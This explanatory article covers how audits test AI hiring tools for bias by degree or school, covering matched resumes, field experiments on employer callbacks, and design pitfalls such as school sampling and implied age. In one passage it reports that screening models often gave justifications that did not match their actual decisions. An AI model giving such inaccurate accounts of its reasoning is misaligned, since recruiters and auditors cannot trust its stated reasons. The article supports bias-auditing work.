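# How audits test AI hiring tools for bias by degree or school

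## Degrees, schools and automated resume screening

An audit for education bias tests whether a hiring tool judges the same applicant differently when the degree or school on the resume changes. Many of these tools now run on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, which employers use to read resumes, score or rank applicants, and write short assessments for recruiters. The auditor changes only the education entry on a resume and has the tool judge each version. Social scientists have long tested human employers the same way, by sending them paired applications and counting the replies.

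Software that sorts applicants is older than language models. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes how, after 2022, a tool could take in a whole application file (resume, essays, interview transcripts) and return what looks like a reasoned assessment of the candidate.

Estimates of how many employers screen resumes with AI vary with the question asked. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% said their organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share using AI to screen resumes is probably lower. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asked about screening directly in early 2025. In its *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025), only 11% of 169 employers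 said they used AI to screen resumes. That sample is small and the figure is getting old.

Some estimates are much higher. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of over 90% of US employers, but that figure counts hiring algorithms in general. It is unlikely to describe AI screening across all firms, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from US Census data that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function around the start of 2026. AI use is much more common among large employers, which receive many of the applications.

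### One application, step by step

Suppose Dana Mills applies to a large insurer for a job as a junior financial analyst. Her resume lists a bachelor's degree in economics, two years in a claims department and a working knowledge of SQL, a language for querying databases.

An applicant first fills in an online form, which may ask whether she has a bachelor's degree. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined this stage in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), which draws on talks with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings* from that work, some of these employers opened with yes-or-no "kill questions" on the right to work in the UK and on required qualifications or skills. A wrong answer ends the application. Education is a hard filter here, applied by a fixed rule rather than weighed by a model. An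 auditor who sends resumes straight to the language model will miss this filter, however many applicants it removes.

If Dana passes, software parses her resume by extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employer, job title, degree, school and dates. The language model then compares the result with the job description. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a reference design for such a screener. In this design, the employer specifies the qualifications it seeks and, separately, the rules for advancing a candidate based on an assessment. The model interprets the resume against both.

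Education can enter the judgment at this point in two ways that look the same from outside. The insurer may have asked for a degree in economics or finance, in which case Dana's degree is an input to her score because the insurer chose to consider it. But the model also receives the name of her school, which the job description may not mention. The model's training text contains a lot about which universities are selective and what their graduates go on to do, so it may infer from the name alone that Dana is able or hard-working. The insurer never asked for that inference and may not know that it happens.

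According to Roy and colleagues, a resume screening tool may return a shortlist recommendation, a grade, a numerical score, a separate assessment of each qualification, or a comparison among candidates, depending on the request. The employer or vendor then has to turn that output into an action. The best public evidence on that step comes from a tool that does not read resumes. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The pymetrics model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received that result. The average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many to read, and employers typically rejected the people the model had not recommended.

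With a cut-off of this kind, a small change in score matters only if it moves an applicant across the cut-off. If the name of Dana's school raised her score from 0.49 to 0.51, it would decide her application, whereas a rise from 0.78 to 0.80 would not affect the outcome.

Many tools also produce a summary or a list of reasons for the recruiter. A summary that opens with a famous university can influence the recruiter even if the score ignored the school. Roy and colleagues found that the models they tested often gave justifications that did not match their decisions, so a summary that omits the school is only weak evidence that the school did not affect the decision.

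Human review is nominally the last step. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported human decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, another part of the ICO's report, describes a manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager is trained to review all the candidates but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, and its main conclusion is that many employers who automate recruitment probably make such decisions. Even people who review candidates properly are not fully independent of the tool. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that a model's biased recommendations alter reviewers' decisions.

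An education entry that lowers an applicant's score by a point does the most damage near the bottom of the ranking, where the score alone may decide the outcome. Near the top, the score is one influence on the person who decides.

### What an education entry can signal

An education signal is anything on a resume that tells the reader about schooling. Auditors can vary several, and they carry different information.

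- Level: a high-school diploma, an associate, bachelor's or master's degree, a doctorate. This is the signal that employers most often write into a job description as a requirement.
- School: the institution's name. Auditors usually group schools by prestige, meaning standing on some stated yardstick such as a ranking band or an admission rate.
- Field: economics, nursing, history. Human recruiters of new graduates care about this far more than about the school. Of 167 employers who answered NACE, 156 said they consider an applicant's major and 54 the school's reputation.
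- Mode of study: on campus or online, full-time or part-time.
- Country: where the applicant studied. A foreign degree may also prompt guesses about nationality, language or the right to work.
- Absence of a degree: no entry at all, an unfinished course, or a certificate in place of a degree. About half of the employers in the NACE survey had some roles in which experience could stand in for a degree, though when NACE asked how often they actually hired such a person, the most common answer was less than a quarter of the time.

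Résumés usually list grades, honours and the year of graduation next to the school. To measure the effect of the school alone, an auditor has to keep these details constant, especially the year, because it indicates the applicant's approximate age.

The signals also enter the screening process at different points. Degree level and the lack of a degree are easy to use in a hard filter. Employers seldom filter explicitly on the school's name, so it mostly affects the score and the summary, where its influence is harder to see. This is one reason auditors have taken such an interest in it.

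### A pair of matched resumes

To find out whether the school affects Dana's score, an auditor writes matched resumes, which are versions of one resume that are identical except for the item under test. Comparing real applicants from two universities would not isolate the school's effect, because graduates of a highly selective school may also have better internships, higher grades or more polished resumes, and any of these could cause a gap in scores. The following pair and its scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, are invented.

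| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | BA in economics, 2022 | BA in economics, 2022 |
| School | Columbia University | Eastern Michigan University |
| Experience | Two years, insurance claims | Two years, insurance claims |
| Skills | SQL, spreadsheets | SQL, spreadsheets |
| Model's score | 8 | 7 |

The auditor separately submits two versions of a resume that differ only in the school, with the same job description and instructions. If the scores differ, the cause is either the school or chance, because the experience, skills and degree are the same in both versions. A language model can give identical text different scores, so one pair is not enough to tell which. Auditors therefore repeat the swap across many resumes and jobs. The education effect is the average change in the tool's judgment when only the education signal changes.

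In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed the applicant's name and school on real resumes and had 12 language models score the results. They started with 400 pairs of a resume and a job description, ten for each of 40 occupational groups, half of them good matches and half poor ones. They made 80 variants of each pair, and each model scored all 32,000 variants from 1 to 10. The schools included Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), women's colleges, and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan. These groups differ in more than prestige. Replacing Yale with Howard University, an HBCU, also changes what the resume suggests about the applicant's race, and replacing Yale with Smith College, a women's college, changes what it suggests about the applicant's sex.

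### Three things that "bias" can mean

If the one-point gap between Columbia and Eastern Michigan held up over thousands of pairs, many people would call the tool biased, but they could mean any of three things. They may mean only that changing the school's name changes the score. They may mean that the score changes more than the information in the name warrants. Or they may mean that this effect harms a group that the law protects, such as one defined by race or sex.

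A matched-resume audit by itself shows only that the model responds to a change in degree or school. This finding is causal for the model, instructions and jobs that the auditor tested, and it is useful because employers often do not know whether their own tools respond this way. The other two claims need evidence that the paired resumes do not contain.

Whether the model's response is too large depends on how graduates of the two schools with the same experience, skills and field would perform in this job. Some gap is warranted if the Columbia graduates would do better, though a full point could be too much or too little, and no gap is warranted if they wouldn't. Only data on job performance can settle this.

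Harm to a protected group depends on who went to which school and on who applied. Investigators usually measure it by comparing the rates at which a tool passes real applicants from different groups. Across all applications in the pymetrics records, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.9. US regulators start to suspect adverse impact when the ratio falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The models used records of game play that contained no names or schools, so a tool can evidently produce unequal outcomes without any education signal. An audit that finds no response to the school therefore doesn't rule out harm to a protected group.

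A model that overrates one private college relative to another with a very similar student body will make worse recommendations, but it may not harm any protected group. Even a model that weighs a degree exactly as performance data justify may reject more applicants from one racial group if fewer of them hold the degree. In that case, the legal question in the US is whether the requirement relates to the job.

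The distinction hardly matters for names, which may be why it is so often overlooked. Hardly anyone thinks a first name is a legitimate indicator of how well a person will do a job, so any response to it is too large. Because names suggest race and sex, a consistent response also suggests that the tool treats a group differently. Roy and colleagues can therefore apply a simple standard, that the judgment should change when a relevant qualification changes and stay the same when the name does. This standard is hard to apply to schools because a school may indicate training and ability as well as the applicant's family income or race.

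Iso and colleagues apply the logic of the name test to schools. They use regression to estimate how each attribute affects the scores, and count the model as biased in an occupation if the school's coefficient does not shrink to zero, whichever kind of school it favours. Yet they instruct the model to consider "educational background" when rating the match. A model that followed this instruction by giving some weight to the school would fail the test. One can defend the design by reading "educational background" as the degree and field, which stay the same when the school is swapped, so that the school's name should make no difference. But that depends on how much a school's name should matter to an employer, which cannot be determined from the scores.

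## Field experiments that varied the degree or school shown to employers

Economists and sociologists have used correspondence experiments to measure how much a school's name matters to employers. They send matched applications from invented people to real job openings and usually record whether each one gets a callback, which is a personal reply by phone or email, often with an interview request.

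Earlier experimenters sent pairs of real people of different races to apply for the same job. These studies were not double-blind, so the testers could know what was being studied and behave accordingly. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) describe resume experiments as an attempt to improve on them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan brought resume experiments into mainstream economics in 2004, when they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented resumes under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. The White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports these figures and runs the same kind of test on language models.

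A degree is harder to vary than a name because it takes years to earn, and a resume without one has to account for those years. Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, gave applicants with and without a degree the same work history, since most students now work while they study. They therefore compared someone who worked and studied with someone who only worked. The degree would probably have looked less valuable if they had given the second person extra years of experience.

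### For-profit colleges

Deterding and Pedulla (2016), in *Understanding employers’ responses to for-profit colleges*, report that the number of for-profit colleges in the United States more than tripled between 1990 and 2010, to over 1,100. These colleges cost students more than public colleges do, and little was known about what employers thought of them.

Deming and colleagues sent about 10,500 resumes to business and health vacancies in five large US metropolitan areas in 2014. Most vacancies received four resumes, all from applicants of the same race and sex, with work histories based on those of real job seekers. The researchers randomly assigned a credential to each resume. Employers called back 8.2% of applicants overall, but the rate varied with the credential and the job's requirements.

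| Type of job | Public college | For-profit college | No credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, no bachelor's degree required | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Business, bachelor's degree required | 8.5% | 6.3% online, 7.8% local | none sent |
| Health, no certificate required | 8.9% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Health, certificate required | 5.8% | 4.9% | none sent |

The top row compares associate degrees, which normally take two years, with a high-school diploma, and shows no detectable difference. For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, applicants from large online for-profit colleges did clearly worse than applicants from public ones. The main estimate of the gap is 2 percentage points, or 22%. Applicants from local for-profit colleges with a physical campus did not do significantly worse than those from public ones.

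For health jobs where employers did not ask for a certificate, applicants with one from a for-profit college got less than half as many callbacks as applicants with one from a public college. Where employers did ask for a certificate, the gap was about one percentage point and could easily be chance. Deming and colleagues suggest that licensing explains the difference. About 70% of the jobs requesting a certificate were for practical nurses and pharmacy technicians, who must pass a state exam, and an employer who knows that an applicant has passed it has less need to judge the applicant by the school. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits evidence they cite from Colombia, where graduates' earnings came to depend less on their college's reputation after the country introduced national exit exams.

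The gap at health jobs with no certificate requirement is statistically significant, but it rests on only about 240 resumes with each kind of certificate and roughly 21 callbacks against 10. In a similar experiment, Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2015, *Do Employers Prefer Workers Who Attend For‐Profit Colleges?*) sent almost 9,000 resumes to openings in six occupational categories. They tested only credentials below the bachelor's degree and chose for-profit colleges with a campus in the area. Deming and colleagues report that the two studies agree on business jobs, where neither a public nor a for-profit associate degree did better than no college at all. But Darolia and colleagues found no difference between public and for-profit credentials at health jobs that required no degree. The penalty for online for-profit bachelor's degrees, which rests on about 4,100 resumes, is the firmer result.

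### Online degrees

No resume in the Deming experiment listed a degree as earned online. Employers had to infer it from college names such as the University of Phoenix, so the penalty reflects a dislike of both online study and for-profit colleges.

In *How Do Online Degrees Affect Labor Market Prospects?*, Lennon (2021) used established universities and varied only whether the degree was online or in person. Lennon sent 1,891 applications from 100 invented recent graduates. Applications with in-person degrees received callbacks 15.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for those with online degrees. This is a very large effect for one detail of an education entry. The result may be out of date, because the applications went out between 2015 and 2017, before the pandemic made online study common.

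Newer experiments suggest a smaller penalty, but none repeats Lennon's test. An experiment by Christopher Bennett early in the pandemic found no significant differences in callbacks among several types of MBA, including online ones. Greer (2023), in *The Labor Market Outcomes of Adult Learners with Online Bachelor's Degrees*, registered a trial with applicants in their thirties, on the theory that a long work history would reassure employers. In a pilot with 196 vacancies, online graduates received 31 callbacks and in-person graduates received 29, too few to rule out even a substantial penalty.

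The most recent study, *Examining Employers' Perceptions of Online Credentials* (Rossman, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), is a survey experiment. In December 2025, the researchers showed 543 US hiring professionals 12 pairs of hypothetical candidates each and had them choose one from each pair to interview. An online degree lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.5 percentage points. Two years of relevant experience, compared with none, raised it by 21.4 points, and a field of study unrelated to the job lowered it by 15.1. The online penalty was 3.9 points in industries where online degrees are uncommon and close to zero in business, health and education.

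These choices had no consequences for anyone, and people may be more generous to online graduates in a survey than in their own hiring. About a quarter of the respondents with college degrees had earned their highest one entirely online, which may also have made the results more favorable to online graduates. The effect is hard to compare with a drop in callback rates. In a forced choice, the average candidate is chosen half the time, so 2.5 points is a relative drop of only 4.9%, whereas the 7.3-point drop in Lennon's study nearly halved the callback rate.

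### Selective colleges

The experiments seem to contradict one another on school prestige. In a study published in 2015, S. Michael Gaddis applied for about 1,000 jobs with matched pairs of Black and White candidates, some with degrees from elite universities such as Harvard and others with degrees from less selective ones. Elite degrees brought more responses for both groups, but Black graduates of elite universities did only about as well as White graduates of less selective ones. The jobs that drew responses for Black candidates also paid about $3,000 less than those that did for White candidates.

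Deming and colleagues compared applicants from more and less selective public universities, such as the University of California and the Cal State system. Both groups had a callback rate of 8.5%. Mihut (2021) sent 2,400 applications for IT and accounting jobs in the US, the UK and Australia, and also found that prestige did not matter (*Does university prestige lead to discrimination in the labour market?*). By contrast, Nogales, Córdova and Urquidi sent 2,848 resumes to 1,424 firms in Bolivia and found that applicants from well-regarded universities were about 40% more likely to hear back (*Impact of university reputation on employment opportunities*).

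Much of this disagreement probably comes from the schools each experimenter chose. Harvard differs much more from an ordinary state university than one Californian public university does from another. Rossman and colleagues found that hiring professionals marked down colleges that admit more than 85% of applicants but hardly distinguished among the rest. However, their top category included every college that admits less than half of its applicants. Harvard was therefore grouped with many much less famous colleges, so the survey provides little evidence about elite names.

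Attending a more selective college also helped more with better-paid jobs. At business jobs with expected salaries above $65,000, Deming and colleagues found that graduates of selective public universities had an advantage of almost 4 percentage points, on a base of 5.7%. Bloem (2023), in *Time to Baccalaureate Degree in the Labor Market*, found the same pattern with 7,371 resumes sent to entry-level business jobs in seven US cities from January 2022. A more selective public college raised the response rate by 1.7 points, or 13%, across all jobs. The increase was 33% for the better-paid half of jobs and a statistically insignificant 5% for the rest.

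Bloem's positive average still conflicts with the null result in the earlier study by Deming and colleagues, perhaps partly because that study sent each employer a fixed mix of resumes. In Bloem's data, a resume did 4.4 points better when all the other resumes sent to the same job came from selective colleges than when none did. In a fixed mix, a resume from a less selective college always has one more selective-college resume among the others than a resume from a selective college does. If each is sent with three others, that difference is worth about 1.5 points, nearly enough to cancel the 1.7 points that a selective college adds on its own. Bloem avoided this problem by choosing each resume's college at random, independently of the others. Comparing only resumes sent to the same job reintroduces the problem, and when Bloem did this, the advantage fell to 0.2 points. The 4.4-point estimate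 is imprecise, but it fits this drop well.

The rest of the resume probably matters too. Bloem's applicants had worked as baristas, shop assistants and campus tutors, so employers had little besides the college to judge them by. Mihut gave half of the resumes a strong match with the job, and these were 79% more likely to get a callback. A summary from ESRI, an Irish research institute, describes the strong IT resume as having two relevant internships and a degree in an IT-related field. An employer who sees qualifications like these may not care which university awarded the degree. But the result does not show that skills matter more than education, because the "skills match" includes the field of study.

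Occupation may explain some of the rest. Mihut chose accounting and IT because how well an applicant's skills fit the job is easier to measure in those fields, and employers may also find it easier to judge. Deming and colleagues likewise found a smaller for-profit penalty in accounting and finance than in sales and marketing, although that difference could be due to chance.

### What carries over to a language model

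Audits of AI models can also use matched resumes, and can match them more strictly. Four identical resumes would make an employer suspicious, so Bloem gave each one a different name, font, layout and work history, and waited at least three hours between submissions. Such resumes match only on average, over thousands of applications. When a model processes each application in a separate session, it has no access to the others, so the auditor can submit resumes that are identical except for one line.

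Tests are also much easier to repeat on AI models than on employers. Greer calculated that detecting a 30% difference in callbacks would take 1,098 vacancies, with two applications sent to each. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications.

But those thousands of answers all come from one model under one set of instructions, whereas a field experiment averages over many employers with different tastes and so gives evidence about the labour market. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.1 points, much as human employers had. All 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3 points. Auditors therefore can't safely assume that models have inherited employers' views of colleges, or that results for one model apply to another.

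Models also probably recognise more colleges than recruiters do. In a survey that Deming and colleagues cite, 76% of employers had not heard of a given local for-profit college, and half had not heard of a given online chain. Deterding and Pedulla's experiment included an invented college. From this and the other for-profit experiments, Rossman and colleagues conclude that employers appear to value a for-profit degree about as much as a high-school diploma or a degree from a fictional university. Some of the recruiters' indifference may therefore come from not knowing the colleges. A model whose training data covered an obscure college could respond to its name where a recruiter would not.

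Bloem's finding about companion resumes is relevant when a model compares or ranks several candidates at once. An auditor who always includes one resume from a famous school in the batch could repeat the mistake that may have hidden the effect of school selectivity in the Deming experiment.

The largest difference from an audit of a model is that a callback is a real decision. It takes the employer's time, and an employer with few interview slots has to turn most people away. A model given one resume at a time can approve every applicant, and no one is hired or rejected as a result. Competition seems to affect which details count. Bloem also varied whether applicants had taken four or six years to finish their degree, which made no clear difference overall. At jobs with more applicants than the median, however, applicants who took six years got 17% fewer responses, or 16% fewer in the version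 that Bloem (2025) later published. The median job had fewer than about 30 applicants, whereas the average position in the pymetrics records drew about 2,400. Employers facing that many applicants might put more weight on small differences in education than these experiments suggest.

As a benchmark, callbacks show what employers prefer but not whether they are right. Deming and colleagues stress that they measured perceptions of applicants and could not tell whether employers doubted the teaching at for-profit colleges or the students who go there. The benchmark also isn't purely human, because by 2014 large companies were already using software to narrow down applicants by criteria that included the school they attended. Such software may have rejected some of the applications that got no response in the experiments.

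## Changing the education entry in an otherwise identical resume

An auditor can replace "Columbia University" with "Eastern Michigan University" and leave the rest of the resume unchanged. This swap can alter what a model infers about the applicant's home region, family and race, as well as the school's prestige.

These side effects matter only if the audit is meant to explain a gap in scores. Swapping the school names is enough to show an insurer whether its tool scores Columbia graduates above otherwise identical Eastern Michigan graduates. But if the auditor wants to claim that the tool rewards prestige, anything else that comes with the name could also explain the gap.

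The stronger claim requires what Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call information equivalence. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if changing one to the other doesn't alter readers' beliefs about background facts. In the paper's main example, people who read that a country is "a democracy" become more likely to think it is in Europe. The experiment still measures the effect of the words, but that effect may not resemble the effect of democracy itself.

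### Choosing the base resumes

The auditor first needs base resumes to alter. Real resumes have the detail and untidiness of those employers receive, but they contain personal information, so Iso and colleagues could not publish theirs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,484 anonymised resumes from a public collection. All but one give the employer as "Company Name". This prevents a famous employer from affecting the result, but it may also make a model rely more on the school than it would in practice.

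Some auditors write the resumes themselves. Gao and colleagues filled in a template with schools and employers from databases matched to each job's location and industry. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 1,073 synthetic resumes for 232 job titles, built from the task descriptions in O*NET, a US database of occupations. These resumes cover a wide range of work, but because they are based on official task descriptions, they probably match their occupations more closely than most real resumes do.

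Gao and colleagues object to audits that use scraped resumes, because the candidates differ in quality. Their objection holds for audits that give each group a different set of resumes, but an audit can still use real resumes if each one appears in every version.

Another risk with public documents is that the model may have been trained on them. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of audit on peer review, using scientific papers instead of resumes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten papers, so they reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A model is much less likely to recognise an ordinary accountant's resume, but checking takes little effort.

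### What else comes with a school's name

Changing the school on Dana Mills's resume for the analyst job from Columbia to Eastern Michigan also changes the school's location from New York to the Midwest. It replaces a private university that rejects most applicants with a public one that accepts most of them and whose students come from less wealthy families on average. Spelman College, which Iso and colleagues include among their historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), is also a women's college, so a tool's response to it could be related to race or sex.

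A model might also favour a school because its name is familiar, since large, famous universities appear in far more of its training text than small colleges do. Prestige and familiarity usually go together, but an auditor can include schools where they don't, which helps to show which of the two the scores follow. Haverford College is selective and small, whereas the University of Alabama is much easier to get into and, partly thanks to football, much better known. An invented college can show how the model treats a name it has never encountered.

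Careful pairing removes some of the differences between schools. Howell and colleagues paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. This keeps region roughly constant, and all four schools teach the subjects in the test. But both prestigious schools are private and the other two are public, so a difference in results could reflect that as well as prestige. For Dana, the University of Michigan would be a better match for Eastern Michigan than Columbia is, because the two Michigan schools are both public and in neighbouring cities.

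No two schools will match on everything but prestige, so the auditor has to decide in advance which differences count as part of prestige. The schools can differ in selectivity, which is part of what most people mean by prestige, but they should be matched on region, which is not.

### Why each category needs several schools

Suppose that an auditor uses Columbia to represent prestigious schools and Eastern Michigan to represent the rest. Each school's average score combines an effect of its category with a quirk of its own, u, so the gap between them is

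gap = (prestigious average − other average) + (u for Columbia − u for Eastern Michigan).

An audit that compares only one pair of schools can't separate the effect of the school category from the quirks of the two schools. The quirks are the same on every resume, so the audit needs more schools, not more resumes. If the quirks had a standard deviation of 0.2 points (an invented figure), they alone would give the gap between two single schools a standard deviation of 0.28. With four schools in each category, this would fall to 0.14, and with twenty, to 0.06.

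Keita and colleagues faced the same problem with names. With only a few names per group, they could not have separated the effect of the group from the effect of those particular names, so they used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group. There are only eight Ivy League universities, so an auditor can use them all. For larger categories, it is better to define the category first, for example by a range of admission rates, and then draw schools from it at random. Auditors who pick schools by hand tend to pick the most famous ones, and a result for Harvard and Stanford may not hold for the rest of the top fifty.

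### Making the new school fit

After changing the school, the auditor has to find every other detail on the resume tied to the old one. Dana might have written for a campus newspaper, won a scholarship that only Columbia awards, or held a part-time job in Manhattan during term. The auditor has to remove these details or replace them with ones that fit either school. The new school must also have taught Dana's field in the year on the resume. The name of the degree can reveal the swap too, since Harvard, for example, calls its bachelor of arts an AB. If the auditor also varies the applicant's name, a man's name shouldn't appear with a bachelor's degree from Smith, which is a women's college.

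Changing the school can also change where the applicant appears to have lived. If Dana's address stays in New York, the Eastern Michigan version describes someone who moved several hundred miles, while the Columbia version describes someone who may never have left. Verhaest, Bogaert and colleagues avoided this problem in a Belgian field experiment, *Do Employers Prefer Overqualified Graduates?*, by placing the applicants' homes and all their colleges in and around Ghent, so that the applicants would look equally willing to move. An auditor of a language model can do the same or leave the address out.

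Honours and grades should stay identical, but they may not mean the same thing at both schools. A model may give more weight to a 3.7 grade average from a very selective university than to a 3.7 from an unselective one. Leaving grades out avoids this, though the model may then infer them from the school's name.

Software can do part of the checking. Keita and colleagues ran a program that rejected any difference between versions of a resume outside the text they had meant to change. Someone still has to read the resumes, because such a program can't catch a line that is the same in both versions but has become false in one of them, such as one listing membership of the Columbia economics society.

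### Checking what the model infers

An auditor who wants to test prestige should also check whether the model recognises it. The simplest way is to ask the model in a separate session, so that the question can't influence the scores. Keita and colleagues showed 504 of their resumes to four models and asked about the applicant's background. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. Most of the failures were responses that the background could not be determined. A model that gives no guess may still respond to the cue when scoring the resume, so a poor result only suggests that the model misses the cue.

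As a less direct check, Howell and colleagues had a model write CVs for their invented authors. The CVs differed greatly depending on the prestige of the author's university. Such CVs can reveal associations that might not appear in a model's answers to direct questions.

Auditors can use the same questions to find beliefs that should not have changed. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which the experimenter asks about background features that were meant to stay constant. For Dana, the auditor could ask where she probably grew up, how well off her parents are and how old she is. If the answers differ between the Columbia and Eastern Michigan versions, a gap in scores may not be due to prestige alone.

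Dafoe and colleagues also tested three remedies on human readers. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details evened out beliefs about those details and others closely correlated with them, but left the rest uneven. If models behave similarly, putting "US citizen" on both resumes would even out inferences about the right to work but not about family income. Describing a situation in which chance decided the attribute tended to even out all the background beliefs. This third remedy is hard to apply to resumes, which do not normally say that a lottery chose the applicant's college.

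When resumes differ in several ways at once, auditors can also separate the effects by testing the differences in combination. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions. The researchers then paired each name header with both kinds of description on 300 resumes. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

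### Separating prestige from country

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) used crossing to separate a university's prestige from its country. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios. Six scenarios were about hiring research scientists, and the others covered graduate admissions, business loans, health research grants and development policy. Each candidate appeared under an Anglo, a Latino and an Arabic name, and the choice of name made no significant difference.

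In the first experiment, candidates from MIT scored 0.297 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Candidates from universities in Chile and Colombia scored in between. MIT was both the most prestigious of the four universities and the only one in the United States, so either prestige or location could explain the gap.

The second experiment used one university for each combination of prestige and country. UNAM is Mexico's national university, and Framingham State is a little-known public university in Massachusetts. These are the average scores over 1,440 responses.

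| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT, 7.758 | UNAM, 7.525 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State, 7.467 | Guayaquil, 7.447 |

The prestige effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.185 points (95% confidence interval 0.093 to 0.275). The country effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, or 0.126 points (0.037 to 0.218). Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters about one and a half times as much as country.

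The data do not establish that prestige matters more than country. The prestige effect minus the country effect equals the score difference between UNAM, which has the advantage in prestige, and Framingham State, which has the advantage in country. UNAM leads by 0.058 points, but the interval runs from −0.072 to 0.186, so it is unclear which university scores higher. In the hiring scenarios, the country effect was larger, at 0.187 points (0.062 to 0.312) compared with 0.160 (0.035 to 0.292) for prestige, but the difference is again small relative to the uncertainty.

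The effects also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a prestige effect of 0.244 and almost no country effect (0.022), Gemini 2.0 Flash showed equal effects for both (0.206), and neither effect was statistically significant for Llama.

A more serious weakness is that each cell contains only one university. MIT scores well above the other three, which are within 0.08 points of one another. If the models gave MIT a bonus of 0.28 points and treated the others alike, the same arithmetic would produce a prestige effect of 0.14 and a country effect of 0.14, both inside the published intervals. It is quite plausible that a model would single out MIT, especially for research scientists.

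UNAM and MIT also differ in prestige, which may explain some of the apparent country effect. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache place UNAM between 100th and 200th in the QS world ranking, which would put it a tier below MIT by the bands they used in their first experiment. They acknowledge that the scenarios also named each university's city, so the models may have responded to the place as well.

The safest conclusion is that these models scored an MIT candidate slightly higher than the same candidate from any of the other three universities. The hiring result comes from 288 responses about one kind of job. All four models are small, and three came out before spring 2025. The crossed design is sound, and it could answer the question with ten or twenty universities in each cell.

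### Degree level and the years it takes

Degree level needs separate treatment because of the time a degree takes. For someone who never studies and works at once,

years since high school = years studying + years working + years doing neither.

If a two-year master's is added to a resume, the applicant must either be two years older or have spent two fewer years on something else, such as work.

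Verhaest and colleagues let age vary with the degree. They sent pairs of applications to real vacancies in Belgium that asked for a bachelor's degree. Both applicants had finished studying in June 2014, but the one with a master's was 23 and the one with a bachelor's was 21. The researchers could have made the ages equal by giving the younger man two years of unemployment or delayed study, but they thought either would count heavily against him. They also regarded being older as part of taking a master's. Employers were 19% more likely to invite the applicant with the master's directly to an interview.

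Belgian resumes in that experiment gave a date of birth. American resumes usually omit it, but a model can estimate age from the year of the bachelor's degree. Suppose Dana applies for the analyst job in July 2024. She finished her bachelor's degree in 2022, at 22, and has worked in claims since. An auditor could add a master's in economics to her resume in several ways.

| Version | Degrees | Claims job | Implied age | What the comparison tests |
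|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base resume | BA 2022 | 2022–24 | 24 | |
| Study in place of work | BA 2022, MA 2024 | none | 24 | Against the base: two years of study versus two years of work |
| Same experience, older | BA 2020, MA 2022 | 2022–24 | 26 | Against the base: the master's plus two years of age |
| Part-time study | BA 2022, MA 2024 | 2022–24 | 24 | Against the base: the master's plus the ability to study while working |
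| Empty years | BA 2020 | 2022–24 | 26 | Against "same experience, older": the master's versus an unexplained gap |
| Unfinished master's | BA 2020, left MA in 2022 | 2022–24 | 26 | Against "same experience, older": finishing versus leaving |

None of these comparisons isolates the degree. "Study in place of work" comes closest to the choice Dana faced in 2022, but a low score for the master's version might only reflect the weight the model gives experience. "Same experience, older" suits an employer who wants to know how the tool treats two people with equal experience. If the master's raises the score in both that version and the part-time one, neither age nor the ability to combine work and study is likely to fully explain the increase, because the two versions change different things besides the degree.

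Even if the resume leaves out dates, the model can still infer that someone with a master's is older, and the auditor no longer controls what age it infers.

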